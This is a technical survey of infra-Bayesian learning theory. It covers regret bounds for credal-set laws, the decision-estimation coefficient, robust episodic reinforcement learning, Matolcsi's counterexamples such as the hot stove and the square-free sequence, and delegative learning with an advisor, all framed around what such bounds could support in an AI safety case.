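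Optimism keeps the regret low because the true parameter value is very probably still in the set, so the chosen value has a maximin reward at least as high as the true one. If the average outcome agrees with the chosen value, the agent has earned at least that much. Otherwise, the algorithm can eventually exclude that value. The agent can still observe the frequency of the first symptom even though the environment can vary the second freely. Kosoy shows that about $Z^2$ large reductions, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to make the set so thin that the remaining errors add little regret.

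The resulting bound is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{R}{\sigma}\,Z^{2}\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}+Z^{2}C\Big).$$

Here $W$ is the number of independent equations in each law, and $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. $R$ measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters, much like the condition number of a matrix. The equations of a law cut a flat slice through the space of all outcome distributions, and $\sigma$ is the sine of the angle at which that slice meets the edge of the space. If the slice only grazes the edge, a tiny error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes are possible. When a law fixes a single probability, $\sigma$ is 1. When it fixes the probabilities of $n$ logically independent events, $\sigma$ is at least $1/n$.

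For finitely many outcomes, Kosoy also gives a version with every constant written out, which meets part of the rate condition. For the two-symptom patient, $Z=2$, $W=1$, $\sigma=1$, $R\le 8$, and each month has four possible outcomes. With well-chosen settings, the bound on average regret falls below 1% of the reward range after roughly $3\times10^{13}$ months. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, because the proof is designed to get the right growth rate, not small constants, but a safety case that cites the theorem can use only the proved figure.

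Regret grows far more slowly when there is a gap between the laws. Suppose that whenever acting on the wrong law would reduce reward, the outcomes that law allows for the chosen action differ by at least $g$ from those the true law allows. The same algorithm then has regret of order $\frac{R^2W^{5/3}Z^4}{\sigma^2 g}\ln T$. Any safety case that used this bound would need evidence for the size of $g$.

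### Which constants are unavoidable

Kosoy proves that some dependence on $Z$, $R$ and $\sigma$ is necessary. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the setting, and an existing lower bound for them shows that regret must grow at least in proportion to $Z\sqrt{T}$. The dependence on $R$ must be at least as strong as $R^{1/3}$, and the dependence on $1/\sigma$ must be at least roughly a square root. Whether the bound must depend on $W$ is unknown.

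The lower bound for $\sigma$ also explains why the theorem requires equations. Kosoy constructs a family of laws that approach inequalities as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Regret in that limit grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For $D=5$, this is the usual $\sqrt{T}$. For $D=21$, the exponent is 0.9, and at that rate, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds.

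This restriction matters for safety cases because their evidence usually consists of inequalities. A hospital can often show from its records that at most 5% of patients react badly to a drug, but it can rarely show that the expected rate is exactly some function of the dose with a few unknown parameters. The lower bound does not exclude every class of inequalities, and the difficulty disappears when there are few actions. But a regret bound for equations does not carry over to inequalities just because the two classes have the same dimension.

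### Hindsight as a benchmark

Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory that covers both bandits and episodic reinforcement learning. They had to choose between two benchmarks, the maximin value and the performance of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Work on adversarial problems usually uses the hindsight benchmark, which is more demanding because it also counts opportunities that the true law did not guarantee.

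For bandits with few actions, an agent can have low regret against hindsight. In longer episodes it becomes extremely hard, as Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved for an agent that faces an opponent whose moves it cannot see. If each episode has $H$ steps, regret over $T$ episodes must in the worst case be of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^{H}\,T},\;T\big\}.$$

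With 40 steps, $2^H$ is about a trillion. For around the first trillion episodes, the lower bound grows linearly in $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee any learning. Even an algorithm that matched the bound would need about $10^{16}$ episodes to reach an average regret of 0.01. Appel and Kosoy cite this result as their reason for using the maximin value, which avoids the exponential growth.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

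In each round, a good learner should either earn a high reward or gain useful information. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses, measures how much reward a learner may have to give up in a round that teaches it little. Appel and Kosoy adapted the coefficient to laws, which required a way to measure how far a belief is from a law.

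Suppose the agent believes that machine A pays with probability 0.5. A law that allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 fits this belief perfectly, since an environment that obeys the law could behave exactly as the agent expects. The reverse does not hold. If the agent believes only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a law that fixes it at 0.5 may be wrong. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance from a credal set $\Psi$ to a credal set $\Phi$:

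$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\;\min_{\nu\in\Phi}\;D(\mu,\nu).$$

On the right, $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance from $\Psi$ to $\Phi$ is zero exactly when $\Phi$ contains all of $\Psi$.

Let $\bar M$ be the agent's current belief and $f^{\bar M}(a)$ the reward it expects from action $a$. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient of a class $\mathcal H$ is

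$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\,\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[V(M)-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent chooses $p$, the probabilities of its actions. An imagined adversary then chooses $\mu$, which assigns the laws weights that add up to at most one. Both expectations are over a law $M$, weighted by $\mu$, and an action $a$ drawn from $p$. The adversary wants laws that have a high maximin value and that the agent's actions would barely distinguish from the agent's belief.

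For example, suppose the agent expects 0.4 from each of two slot machines, A and B. The class contains one law under which A pays with probability at least 0.6 and another under which B does. If the agent always plays A, it learns nothing about B, so the adversary can put full weight on the law about B. The coefficient is then 0.2, which is the reward the agent may be missing in every round. If the agent plays each machine half the time, either law differs from its belief by an average squared distance of about 0.01. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the adversary's weights on these laws can add up to only about 0.1, and the coefficient falls to 0.02.

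An earlier version of the coefficient had a sharp cut-off, so a law counted fully if it was close enough to the belief and otherwise not at all. When they replaced ordinary hypotheses with laws, Appel and Kosoy could not prove any bound on regret for laws beyond the cut-off. In the fuzzy version, a law at twice the squared distance counts half as much.

### From estimates to decisions

The Estimations to Decisions (E2D) algorithm uses this coefficient. In each round, an estimator turns the history into a belief about the outcome of every possible action. E2D then finds the action probabilities $p$ that attain the minimum in the coefficient, draws an action and observes the outcome. It also adds up the squared distances between past beliefs and each law, and drops any law whose total exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$.

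A second number, $\alpha$, limits the estimator's total overestimate of the reward. For ordinary hypotheses, an accurate estimate cannot be very optimistic, but for laws it can. Suppose a true law guarantees that a machine pays with probability at least 0.7. The machine actually pays with probability 0.8, but the estimator always predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, so its distance from the law is zero, yet it is too high by 0.1 in every round.

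If the estimator keeps within both limits, each with probability at least $1-\delta$, then for every law $M$ in the class

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathrm{E2D},M,T)\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the least favourable belief.

The proof divides the regret in each round into two parts. The first is the difference between the reward the agent expected and the reward the environment offered. Over all rounds, these differences sum to at most $\alpha$. The second is the difference between the law's maximin value and the reward the agent expected. This part is at most the coefficient when the belief is within squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the law, and can be as much as $k$ times the coefficient when the squared distance is larger, at $k\varepsilon^2$. The squared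 distances sum to at most $\beta=T\varepsilon^2$ over all rounds, so the rounds with larger distances together add at most $T$ times the coefficient. The last term, $2T\delta$, covers the cases in which the estimator fails.

Appel and Kosoy also supply an estimator, which works like a prediction market. Each law has a simulated bettor that wins money on average when the law is true and the market's odds are far from that law. A pessimistic bettor wins when the odds overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep winning, because it would eventually hold more money than the market contains. So the odds must stay close to every true law and cannot remain too optimistic.

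For a finite class, this gives $\beta=\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. With a million laws and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is about 21, and a million times as many laws would add only about 14. Designers can therefore include very many laws to improve coverage while increasing $\beta$ only slightly. However, a larger class can have a larger coefficient, which may raise the regret much more.

The coefficient shows fairly precisely which classes an agent can learn at a useful rate. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimator's errors grow more slowly than $T$, regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The exact rates are less certain. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ (ignoring the estimator's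 errors), while the lower bound is of order $T^{1/2}$.

For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the theory reduces the regret bound's dependence on the parameter space's dimension $Z$ from $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches the classical theory. With $Z=100$, the bound is about 100 times smaller, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret falls by a factor of about 10,000.

### Learning in episodes

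The second application is to episodic reinforcement learning. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, each starting from the same state. A law is a table that gives a credal set over next states and rewards for every step, state and action. Researchers call this a robust Markov decision process. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot can assign fixed probabilities to how objects move but can describe the people around it only by a set of possible behaviours. Those behaviours may change in response to the robot's earlier actions.

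To apply their theorem, Appel and Kosoy treat an entire episode as one round. The action is then a policy for the whole episode, and the outcome is the full record of states, actions and rewards. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, they show that a suitable version of the coefficient is at most about $\sqrt{HSA}\,\varepsilon$ and that the budget $\beta$ is about $HS^2$, without constants and logarithms. Since $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$, regret is of order

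$$T\cdot\sqrt{HSA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{HS^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

The estimator cannot handle all possible tables directly, so the proof replaces each one with a simpler law. This law specifies one recommended action for each step and state, and requires only that the action's reward, plus a score for the next state, be at least a certain number on average. All other actions are unrestricted. Whenever the original table is true of the world, so is its substitute, and low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the original. The simpler laws are inequalities, which caused trouble in the linear setting but are manageable here because the bound is allowed to grow with the number of states and actions.

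### How many episodes

Tian and colleagues earlier proved a bound of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. Per episode, that bound falls as $T^{-1/3}$, while the new one falls as $T^{-1/2}$. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is smaller only when there are many episodes.

Take a small world with 100 states and 10 actions, so that $S^3A=10^7$. Appel and Kosoy scale the rewards so that a whole episode is worth about 1. Average regret is below 1% when

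$$H\sqrt{\frac{10^{7}}{T}}<0.01,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad T>H^2\times10^{11}.$$

The number of episodes is therefore $10^{11}$ only if an episode has a single step. With 10 steps it is $10^{13}$, and with 100 steps it is $10^{15}$. Rescaling the rewards doesn't reduce these numbers. If each step can earn up to 1, an episode can earn up to $H$, but the regret grows by the same factor. These figures also leave out the constants and logarithms in the bound, which would probably increase them.

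If each patient is an episode of 10 decisions, a hospital that treated a million patients a year would need ten million years to reach $10^{13}$ episodes. Even then, the bound would permit regret equal to the entire reward of $10^{11}$ episodes. Doubling the number of states multiplies the required episodes by eight. A world described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and for episodes of 10 steps the formula gives $10^{25}$ episodes.

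In the small world with 10 steps, the older bound on average regret falls below 1% after about $10^{12}$ episodes, a tenth as many as the new bound requires. (Tian and colleagues did not scale the episode's reward to 1, which accounts for one of the two factors of $H$ in their formula.) The new bound grows more slowly, but it becomes the smaller one only after about $S^7A$ episodes, which is $10^{15}$ here, so the improvement would not help a safety case for a system with a realistic lifetime.

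### Simultaneous moves and stronger benchmarks

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that the two bounds also use different benchmarks. In Tian and colleagues' games, the agent and its opponent move at the same time, whereas in a robust Markov decision process, the environment responds after the agent has acted. Knowing the agent's action can only help an opponent, so the agent's guaranteed value is lower in the robust process.

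A coin game illustrates the difference. The agent and an opponent each show one side of a coin, and the agent earns 1 if the sides match. If they move at the same time, the agent can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the agent's coin first, the agent cannot guarantee itself anything. Under Appel and Kosoy's benchmark for episodes, an agent that loses every round of this game has no regret. Under Tian and colleagues' benchmark, its regret would be 0.5 per round. Kosoy's thesis avoids the problem for simple repeated games by treating each randomised strategy as a separate action, so the opponent may know the probabilities but not which side the coin will show.

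The right benchmark for a safety case depends on what the law leaves undetermined. The lower value is realistic for a hospital, because patients respond to a dose after taking it. It is needlessly low for a system competing with rivals who must commit in advance.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a benchmark that is more demanding when the opponent is less hostile. It is the value the agent could have secured if, in each state, the opponent had been limited to the strategies it used during the run. If the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark is as demanding as the one for ordinary regret in a fixed environment. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in that case, and at most about $T^{2/3}$ against an opponent that changes constantly.

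*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) achieved regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ against any opponent, on the same more demanding benchmark. The paper first shows why the earlier algorithm could not do so. That algorithm estimates the future loss from each state by averaging past results, and these averages react slowly when the opponent changes. Suppose the loss from a state is 0 for 990,000 episodes and then 1 in each of the next 10,000. By the end, the running average has risen to only 0.01. The part of the algorithm that chooses earlier moves has registered a total loss of less than 100, while the agent has lost 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce the delay, but random noise would then distort the estimates more.

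The new algorithm instead keeps many candidate predictions of future losses, learns which ones do well over whole episodes, and combines their recommendations differently in each state. Its regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ now counts the states across all steps. In the example with 10 steps and 100 states at each step, the bound on average regret falls below 1% after about $10^{12}$ episodes and below 0.1% after about $10^{14}$. Both older bounds fall below 0.1% only after about $10^{15}$ episodes. The settings differ slightly, because Liu and colleagues assume that the opponent fixes its policy at the start of each episode, while Appel and Kosoy let the environment react to everything that happens during it.

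### Known rewards, resets and computing time

All these bounds concern a reward that the agent can observe or compute. In Appel and Kosoy's general framework, the reward is a known function of the action and the observation. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose designers want speed, convenience, low fuel consumption and safety. If the reward combines these into one number, the bound does not separately limit crashes, so the values condition requires the reward to give crashes enough weight.

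Coverage is easy to satisfy in the episodic setting if the agent can observe the state, because the class contains every table with the given states and actions, including one that permits anything. The benchmark condition is harder to meet, because the hospital would need evidence for a table that limits what can happen to patients in each condition under each treatment. A separate difficulty is how an agent behaves when good outcomes go beyond what any of its laws explains.

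The theorems handle irreversible harm by weakening the benchmark. Suppose a gentle pull on a slot machine's lever pays 0.6 coins a round, while a hard pull pays 0.7 once and breaks the machine, which then never pays again. A true bandit law has to hold after every possible history, including those in which the machine is broken, so it must allow a gentle pull to pay nothing. Its maximin value is therefore zero, and an agent that breaks the machine in the first round has no regret, so the theorem is correct but gives the owner no protection.

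In the episodic setting, each episode begins in the same state, so a table can describe harm that lasts until the end of an episode. If a patient dies after a wrong dose, the table can represent the death, and the benchmark policy will avoid that dose if a safer treatment exists. The agent may still have to cause some deaths before it learns to avoid it. Harm that continues into later episodes raises the same problem as the broken machine, because the true tables then have to allow for the damage as early as the first step of every episode.

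None of the algorithms with $\sqrt{T}$ bounds in the episodic setting meets the computation condition. E2D chooses a policy for a whole episode, and with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps there are $10^{1000}$ deterministic policies. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an algorithm with a practical running time can match the growth rate of their regret bound. The November 2026 algorithm keeps up to $(HT+1)^S$ tables of predicted losses, or about $10^{13{,}000}$ for a trillion episodes of the same example. Kosoy's thesis does not analyse the running time of IUCB. Liu and colleagues' earlier algorithm is efficient, but its worst-case regret bound is weaker, growing as $T^{2/3}$.

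## What low regret allows in a world that no hypothesis describes

A classical regret bound limits an agent's losses only in the environments in its hypothesis class. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy writes that almost every real-world phenomenon except toy problems lies outside the class that a learning algorithm effectively uses. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy, gives several counterexamples to the idea that an agent with low regret on a broad class will behave sensibly just outside it.

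### A policy that fails on one pattern

In the simplest counterexample, an agent has two actions, X with a loss of 0 per round and Y with a loss of 1. The agent also observes a 0 or a 1 in each round. These observations don't affect its loss, so it should always play X. Suppose its hypothesis class contains only bandits, in which the probabilities of the observations depend only on the current action. Matolcsi considers a policy that plays Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks.

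In any bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If a 0 appears with probability $q$ after Y, the expected number of rounds the agent spends on Y is

$$\frac{1+q}{1-q+q^2}.$$

This is 2 when both observations are equally likely, and its maximum is about 2.15, at $q\approx0.73$. (Matolcsi takes the even case as the worst, a small slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The policy therefore has tiny regret in every bandit, however long it runs. But if the observations alternate, the policy loses a million over a million rounds.

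A little noise in the world would not solve this problem. Another version of the policy plays Y whenever the observations have nearly alternated, with at most $\sqrt{n}$ repeats in $n$ rounds and nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. After 10,000 rounds, the limit is 100 repeats, while a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

A larger class would cover this pattern. A machine with two hidden states can produce the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns all environments with finitely many states (and no traps) has to do well on it. Matolcsi then gives another sequence on which such a policy can still fail, with a 1 at every square-free index and a 0 elsewhere. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so the sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The output of a deterministic machine with finitely many states eventually repeats with some period $m$. This sequence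 never becomes periodic, because if $n$ is square-free and a prime $p$ does not divide $m$, one of the numbers $n+m$, $n+2m$, $n+3m$, ... is divisible by $p^2$. If the machine uses randomness, the probability that it produces the first $k$ terms of the sequence goes to zero as $k$ grows. A policy can therefore play Y for as long as it sees the square-free pattern and still have low regret on the whole class.

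One can add the square-free sequence to the class too, but some other sequence then causes the same failure. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb's 2025 restatement of the case for infra-Bayesianism, cites the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory as a reason this process never ends. These theorems imply that no agent can treat all environments as equally likely, or even treat them all as possible.

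Matolcsi admits that the policy is contrived and that nobody knows why an agent would have such a flaw. A flaw that appeared only on one random string would be harmless because the world is unlikely to produce that string, but a simple process outside the class could easily produce the square-free numbers. Gradient descent might never select such a policy, but a regret bound for the class does not rule it out.

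### How a partial law removes the failure

To see what partial laws add, suppose that every observed 1 now incurs a loss of 10, while Y still incurs a loss 1 greater than X does. Neither action affects the observations.

A class of bandit laws is too small to help with the alternating sequence. A bandit law must hold in every round, and in this world a 1 is certain in every second round, so the only true bandit law is the one that permits anything. Its worst case is a 1 in every round, so the benchmark loss is 10 per round. An agent that always plays Y loses only 6 per round on average and therefore has no regret.

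The failing policy needs a repair here that Matolcsi's version lacks. Some bandit laws limit the number of 1s after X but not after Y, and a policy that never tried X would have high regret on those laws. The repaired policy tries X less and less often, always in a round when the pattern is due to show a 1, and switches to a sound learning algorithm if the pattern breaks. It has low regret on every bandit law, but it plays Y almost all the time in the alternating world.

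A richer class does better. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy extended the learnability theorem for environments with finitely many hidden states to laws. One such law requires a 0 at every index divisible by 4 or 9 and says nothing about the rest. It fixes

$$\frac14+\frac19-\frac1{36}=\frac13$$

of the observations. In the worst case, the other two thirds are all 1s, so an agent that always plays X loses $10\times\frac23\approx6.67$ per round, which is the benchmark. In the square-free sequence, the share of 1s is $6/\pi^2\approx0.608$. An agent that always plays X there loses 6.08 per round, and one that always plays Y loses 7.08. The sequence obeys the law, so the second agent has a regret of at least 0.41 per round. No policy with low regret on this law can play Y throughout the square-free sequence.

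The law still permits a lot of waste. The benchmark is 0.59 higher than the 6.08 that a sensible agent would lose, so an agent could play Y in 59% of rounds without regret on this law. If each play of Y lost only 0.5, the agent could play Y in every round. More detailed laws reduce the waste, but they need more states to track the index.

| Squares whose multiples the law covers | States | Benchmark loss per round | Rounds in which the agent may play Y |
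|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | All |
| 4 | 4 | 7.50 | All |
| 4, 9 | 36 | 6.67 | 59% |
| 4, 9, 25 | 900 | 6.40 | 32% |
| 4, 9, 25, 49 | 44,100 | 6.27 | 19% |

If the class contained every law of this kind, the share would eventually fall towards zero. But the agent would need longer to learn the more detailed laws, and the published bounds are already very large for 100 states.

### Obeying false promises

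Both failing policies were chosen to be bad, so an agent that makes the best use of its prior might avoid such behaviour. Matolcsi shows that it does in one case. If the agent knows that its actions cannot affect the observations, and its prior gives every finite sequence nonzero probability, the policy with the lowest expected loss never plays an action that is worse than another whatever happens.

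This protection disappears if the agent thinks its actions might matter. Suppose the losses are the same as before and the agent's actions never affect anything, but the observations spell out a message in Morse code. According to the message, the agent's actions have had no effect so far, but if it plays Y until round 1,000, the next 1,000 observations will all be zeros. The agent complies and nothing happens. It then receives an apology and an offer of 10,000 zeros for playing Y until round 10,000, and so on.

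Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Matolcsi gives it a prior that includes, for each $n$, a hypothesis that messages appear until round $10^n$ and the reward then follows if the agent has obeyed. Every other hypothesis makes the messages very unlikely, so each time the promised reward fails to arrive, the hypothesis for the next $n$ is the best remaining explanation of the data.

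The agent discounts later losses by a factor $\gamma$ per round, which gives it an effective lifespan of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. At round $t$, it compares a certain cost of 1 now with a saving of 10 at about round $10t$, which it expects with a probability of at least one half. It therefore obeys while

$$\tfrac12\cdot10\cdot\gamma^{9t}>1,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad t<\frac{\ln5}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\approx\frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

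With a lifespan of a million rounds, the agent plays Y until about round 179,000. A more patient agent wastes the same share of its life. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, since each predicts consequences that last a fixed number of rounds and become negligible for a patient enough agent. The class of hypotheses is learnable, but it does not contain the true environment.

An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior over laws makes the same mistake. If the environment were free to choose the observations, the worst case would contain more 1s and no messages. The agent concludes that a law must be forcing the messages to appear, and the only such law with much weight in its prior also requires the promise to be kept.

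### Predicting the regular part of a sequence

A more natural prior might avoid this. Solomonoff induction treats programs as possible explanations of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether it can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. In their main example, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and perhaps impossible for any program to generate. The pattern in the even bits is easy to spot, but the standard convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a computable process to generate the whole sequence.

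If a computable rule makes infinitely many predictions and is always right, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the predicted bits provably tends to 1. Messages in the odd bits that announce exceptions to the rule therefore cannot make its predictions wrong forever. The theorem requires normalised probabilities. Some programs stop producing output, so the raw weights for 0 and 1 add up to less than one, and without rescaling, the probability of the correct bit may never converge to 1.

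The 2011 theorem covers only rules that hold with certainty. Matolcsi conjectures that if each even bit is instead 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else, the predictions converge to 80%. Lattimore and colleagues had listed this kind of case as an open problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, solved it for a modified predictor but not for the ordinary one. The modified predictor uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The device answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox.

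Kusum's theorem concerns rules that keep the probability of the next bit within an interval, which may depend on the history. The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. Whenever the original forecast lies outside the interval, the copy moves it to the nearest end. The copy is computable with the oracle, so it is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses and cannot outperform the predictor by much in the long run. If $d_t$ is the distance from the forecast to the interval in round $t$, then

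$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big]\le\frac{(K+C)\ln2}{2},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 100, the forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds on average, however long the sequence is.

These rules are very close to infra-Bayesian laws. A Bayesian predictor with a rich enough class of hypotheses can learn a partial law even though no single hypothesis describes the whole world, which weakens one argument for infra-Bayesianism. However, the predictor in the theorem needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, and it only makes predictions. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that acted on Solomonoff predictions would resist the Morse messages, because a large promised reward can outweigh its low probability.

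The ordinary predictor's rate of learning is also discouraging. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the total error on the predictable bits stays below a limit set by the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that the total can be infinite, even for the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it. The total grows very slowly with the length of the sequence, but their upper bound contains a factor of $2^k$ for a rule whose program has $k$ bits, and they do not know whether this factor is necessary. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, they found a bound that grows only polynomially with $k$, but it limits a sum of powers of the errors rather than their total.

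### The hot stove

Matolcsi's best-known objection again concerns the agent's slack under its laws. In the example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it has no useful laws about the rest of its life, so it expects the worst there. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The worst-case environment would not include this much luck even if the agent responded by touching the stove, so the agent has no plan for this situation, and touching the stove no longer violates the guarantee.

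Suppose an agent loses 1 from a burn and up to 10 per round from everything else. The benchmark for avoiding the stove is then a loss of 10 per round. If the agent actually loses only 4 per round from everything else, it can touch the stove in every round, lose 5 each time and have no regret. Matolcsi concedes that the example is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if another law in the class explains most of the agent's good luck.

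One proposed repair is to add laws under which the stove burns and everything else has an average loss of at most $c$ per round, for many values of $c$. Matolcsi objects that such a law needs a fixed averaging period. For example, a law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. Suppose one good round is followed by one bad round, then two good by two bad, three good by three bad, and so on. Half of all observations are good in the long run, but every law with a fixed period eventually becomes false, because some run of bad rounds is longer than the period.

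The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, but the law would then have to change with the agent's lifespan, and learnability concerns only fixed laws. To show what goes wrong without this restriction, Matolcsi imagines a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. An agent with a lifespan of a million rounds would have to burn itself 500,000 times to test this. No policy has low regret whether the law is true or false, because testing a false law wastes half the agent's life and not testing a true one forgoes half a lifetime of gold. If the law specified 10,000 burns whatever the lifespan, an agent with a long enough lifespan could test it and still have low regret.

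### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy answered that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do. Chemists playing with strange substances may also have looked foolish before their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that the agent in the story had finished exploring. It had already burned its hand many times, and it seemed odd that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that it would stop touching the stove.

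Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not rule this out, but argued that natural algorithms would behave better. An algorithm like Upper Confidence Bound would touch the stove only if the optimal policy for some plausible hypothesis did so. This argument also needs that policy to be reasonable, and Kosoy looked for a requirement stronger than low regret that would ensure this. One candidate was to require policies that stay optimal when a little noise is added to the law. Suppose the loss is 0 for a good observation and 1 for a bad one, plus 0 for action $a$ and 0.1 for action $b$. Under a law that permits anything, the policy "play $a$, but play $b$ after a good observation" is optimal, because the worst case never contains a good observation. With noise, good observations sometimes occur, so only "always play $a$" remains optimal.

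Kosoy then found a flaw in this requirement. Several laws can be true at once, and under a more specific one $b$ may cause good observations, so there may be no single policy that is optimal under all of them. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be certain that touching it has no hidden benefit. That would explain occasional burns, but the bound in the example allows a burn in every round.

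A reader of Kosoy and Appel's introduction to the theory objected to worst-case reasoning because the worst case is a stroke within seconds, and nobody should plan on that basis. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst case only within each law and has a prior over many laws. One of these laws can limit the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that law. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. Kosoy also argued that averaging over complete descriptions of the world requires falsely assuming that the universe as a whole is simple and easy to compute, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent needs only some of its properties to be so.

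This is a good answer about strokes if the class contains a law that limits them. But what counts as unknowable depends on the class. The 0 at index 25 of the square-free sequence is perfectly predictable, yet an agent whose most detailed law covers only multiples of 4 and 9 has to treat it as unknowable.

Much therefore depends on whether a hypothesis class can be both rich enough and practical. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that one can. A version of Solomonoff's prior limited to fast programs would almost work, but it runs into a hardness result that might not apply to some variant of the prior. Kosoy also takes the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many subjects as a sign that such a prior exists. Another option is to let the agent represent hypotheses symbolically, as people do when they reason about things they cannot simulate.

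Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism is better equipped than classical theory to provide guarantees, but that those proved so far are "pretty weak". The natural next step would be to describe a class of laws that is detailed enough to give good guarantees but small enough to fit inside an agent. Matolcsi doubts that theoretical work will achieve much here, because so much depends on which environments count as realistic. In a separate critical review from the same year, Matolcsi found surprisingly few results for such imposing mathematics, but thought the output impressive for roughly two people over a few years. Matolcsi also questioned the relevance of ideal agents, arguing that a theory of optimisation would hardly have helped Napoleon's schoolteacher to raise a peaceful citizen, and advised newcomers to try the underlying problems themselves before spending months on the formalism.

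These examples show that the coverage and benchmark conditions are harder for a hospital's safety case to satisfy together. If the hospital can accept harm to at most 2% of patients, but the strictest true law in the agent's class guarantees only that harm won't exceed 5%, a record of good results with current patients is not enough. The class also has to contain a true law that explains why those patients do well.

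## Theorems on irreversible harm for agents that can ask for help

Researchers have proved several theorems for worlds with irreversible harm by letting the agent ask someone who already knows the dangers. These theorems use ordinary hypotheses rather than infra-Bayesian laws, but they come closer to a safety property than the robust bounds, under which an agent can permanently break a machine and still have no regret.

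### Delegation to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can hand any single decision to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the world as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result. The world has finitely many states and actions, and it never resets.

In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that lower the reward attainable in the long run, and must take some long-run optimal action with probability greater than a fixed number $\varepsilon$. An advisor who meets both requirements can still be quite bad at the task. If ten drugs are all harmless and only one works, a doctor who picks at random qualifies for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. Always delegating to this doctor would lead to high regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

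The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both the world and the advisor's behaviour. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. From time to time, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes unsafe ones. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

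In the two environments where opposite first moves are traps, the agent needs to ask the advisor only once. The advisor would never make one of the moves under one hypothesis, or the other move under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates the first move. The advisor's move then shows which hypothesis is true.

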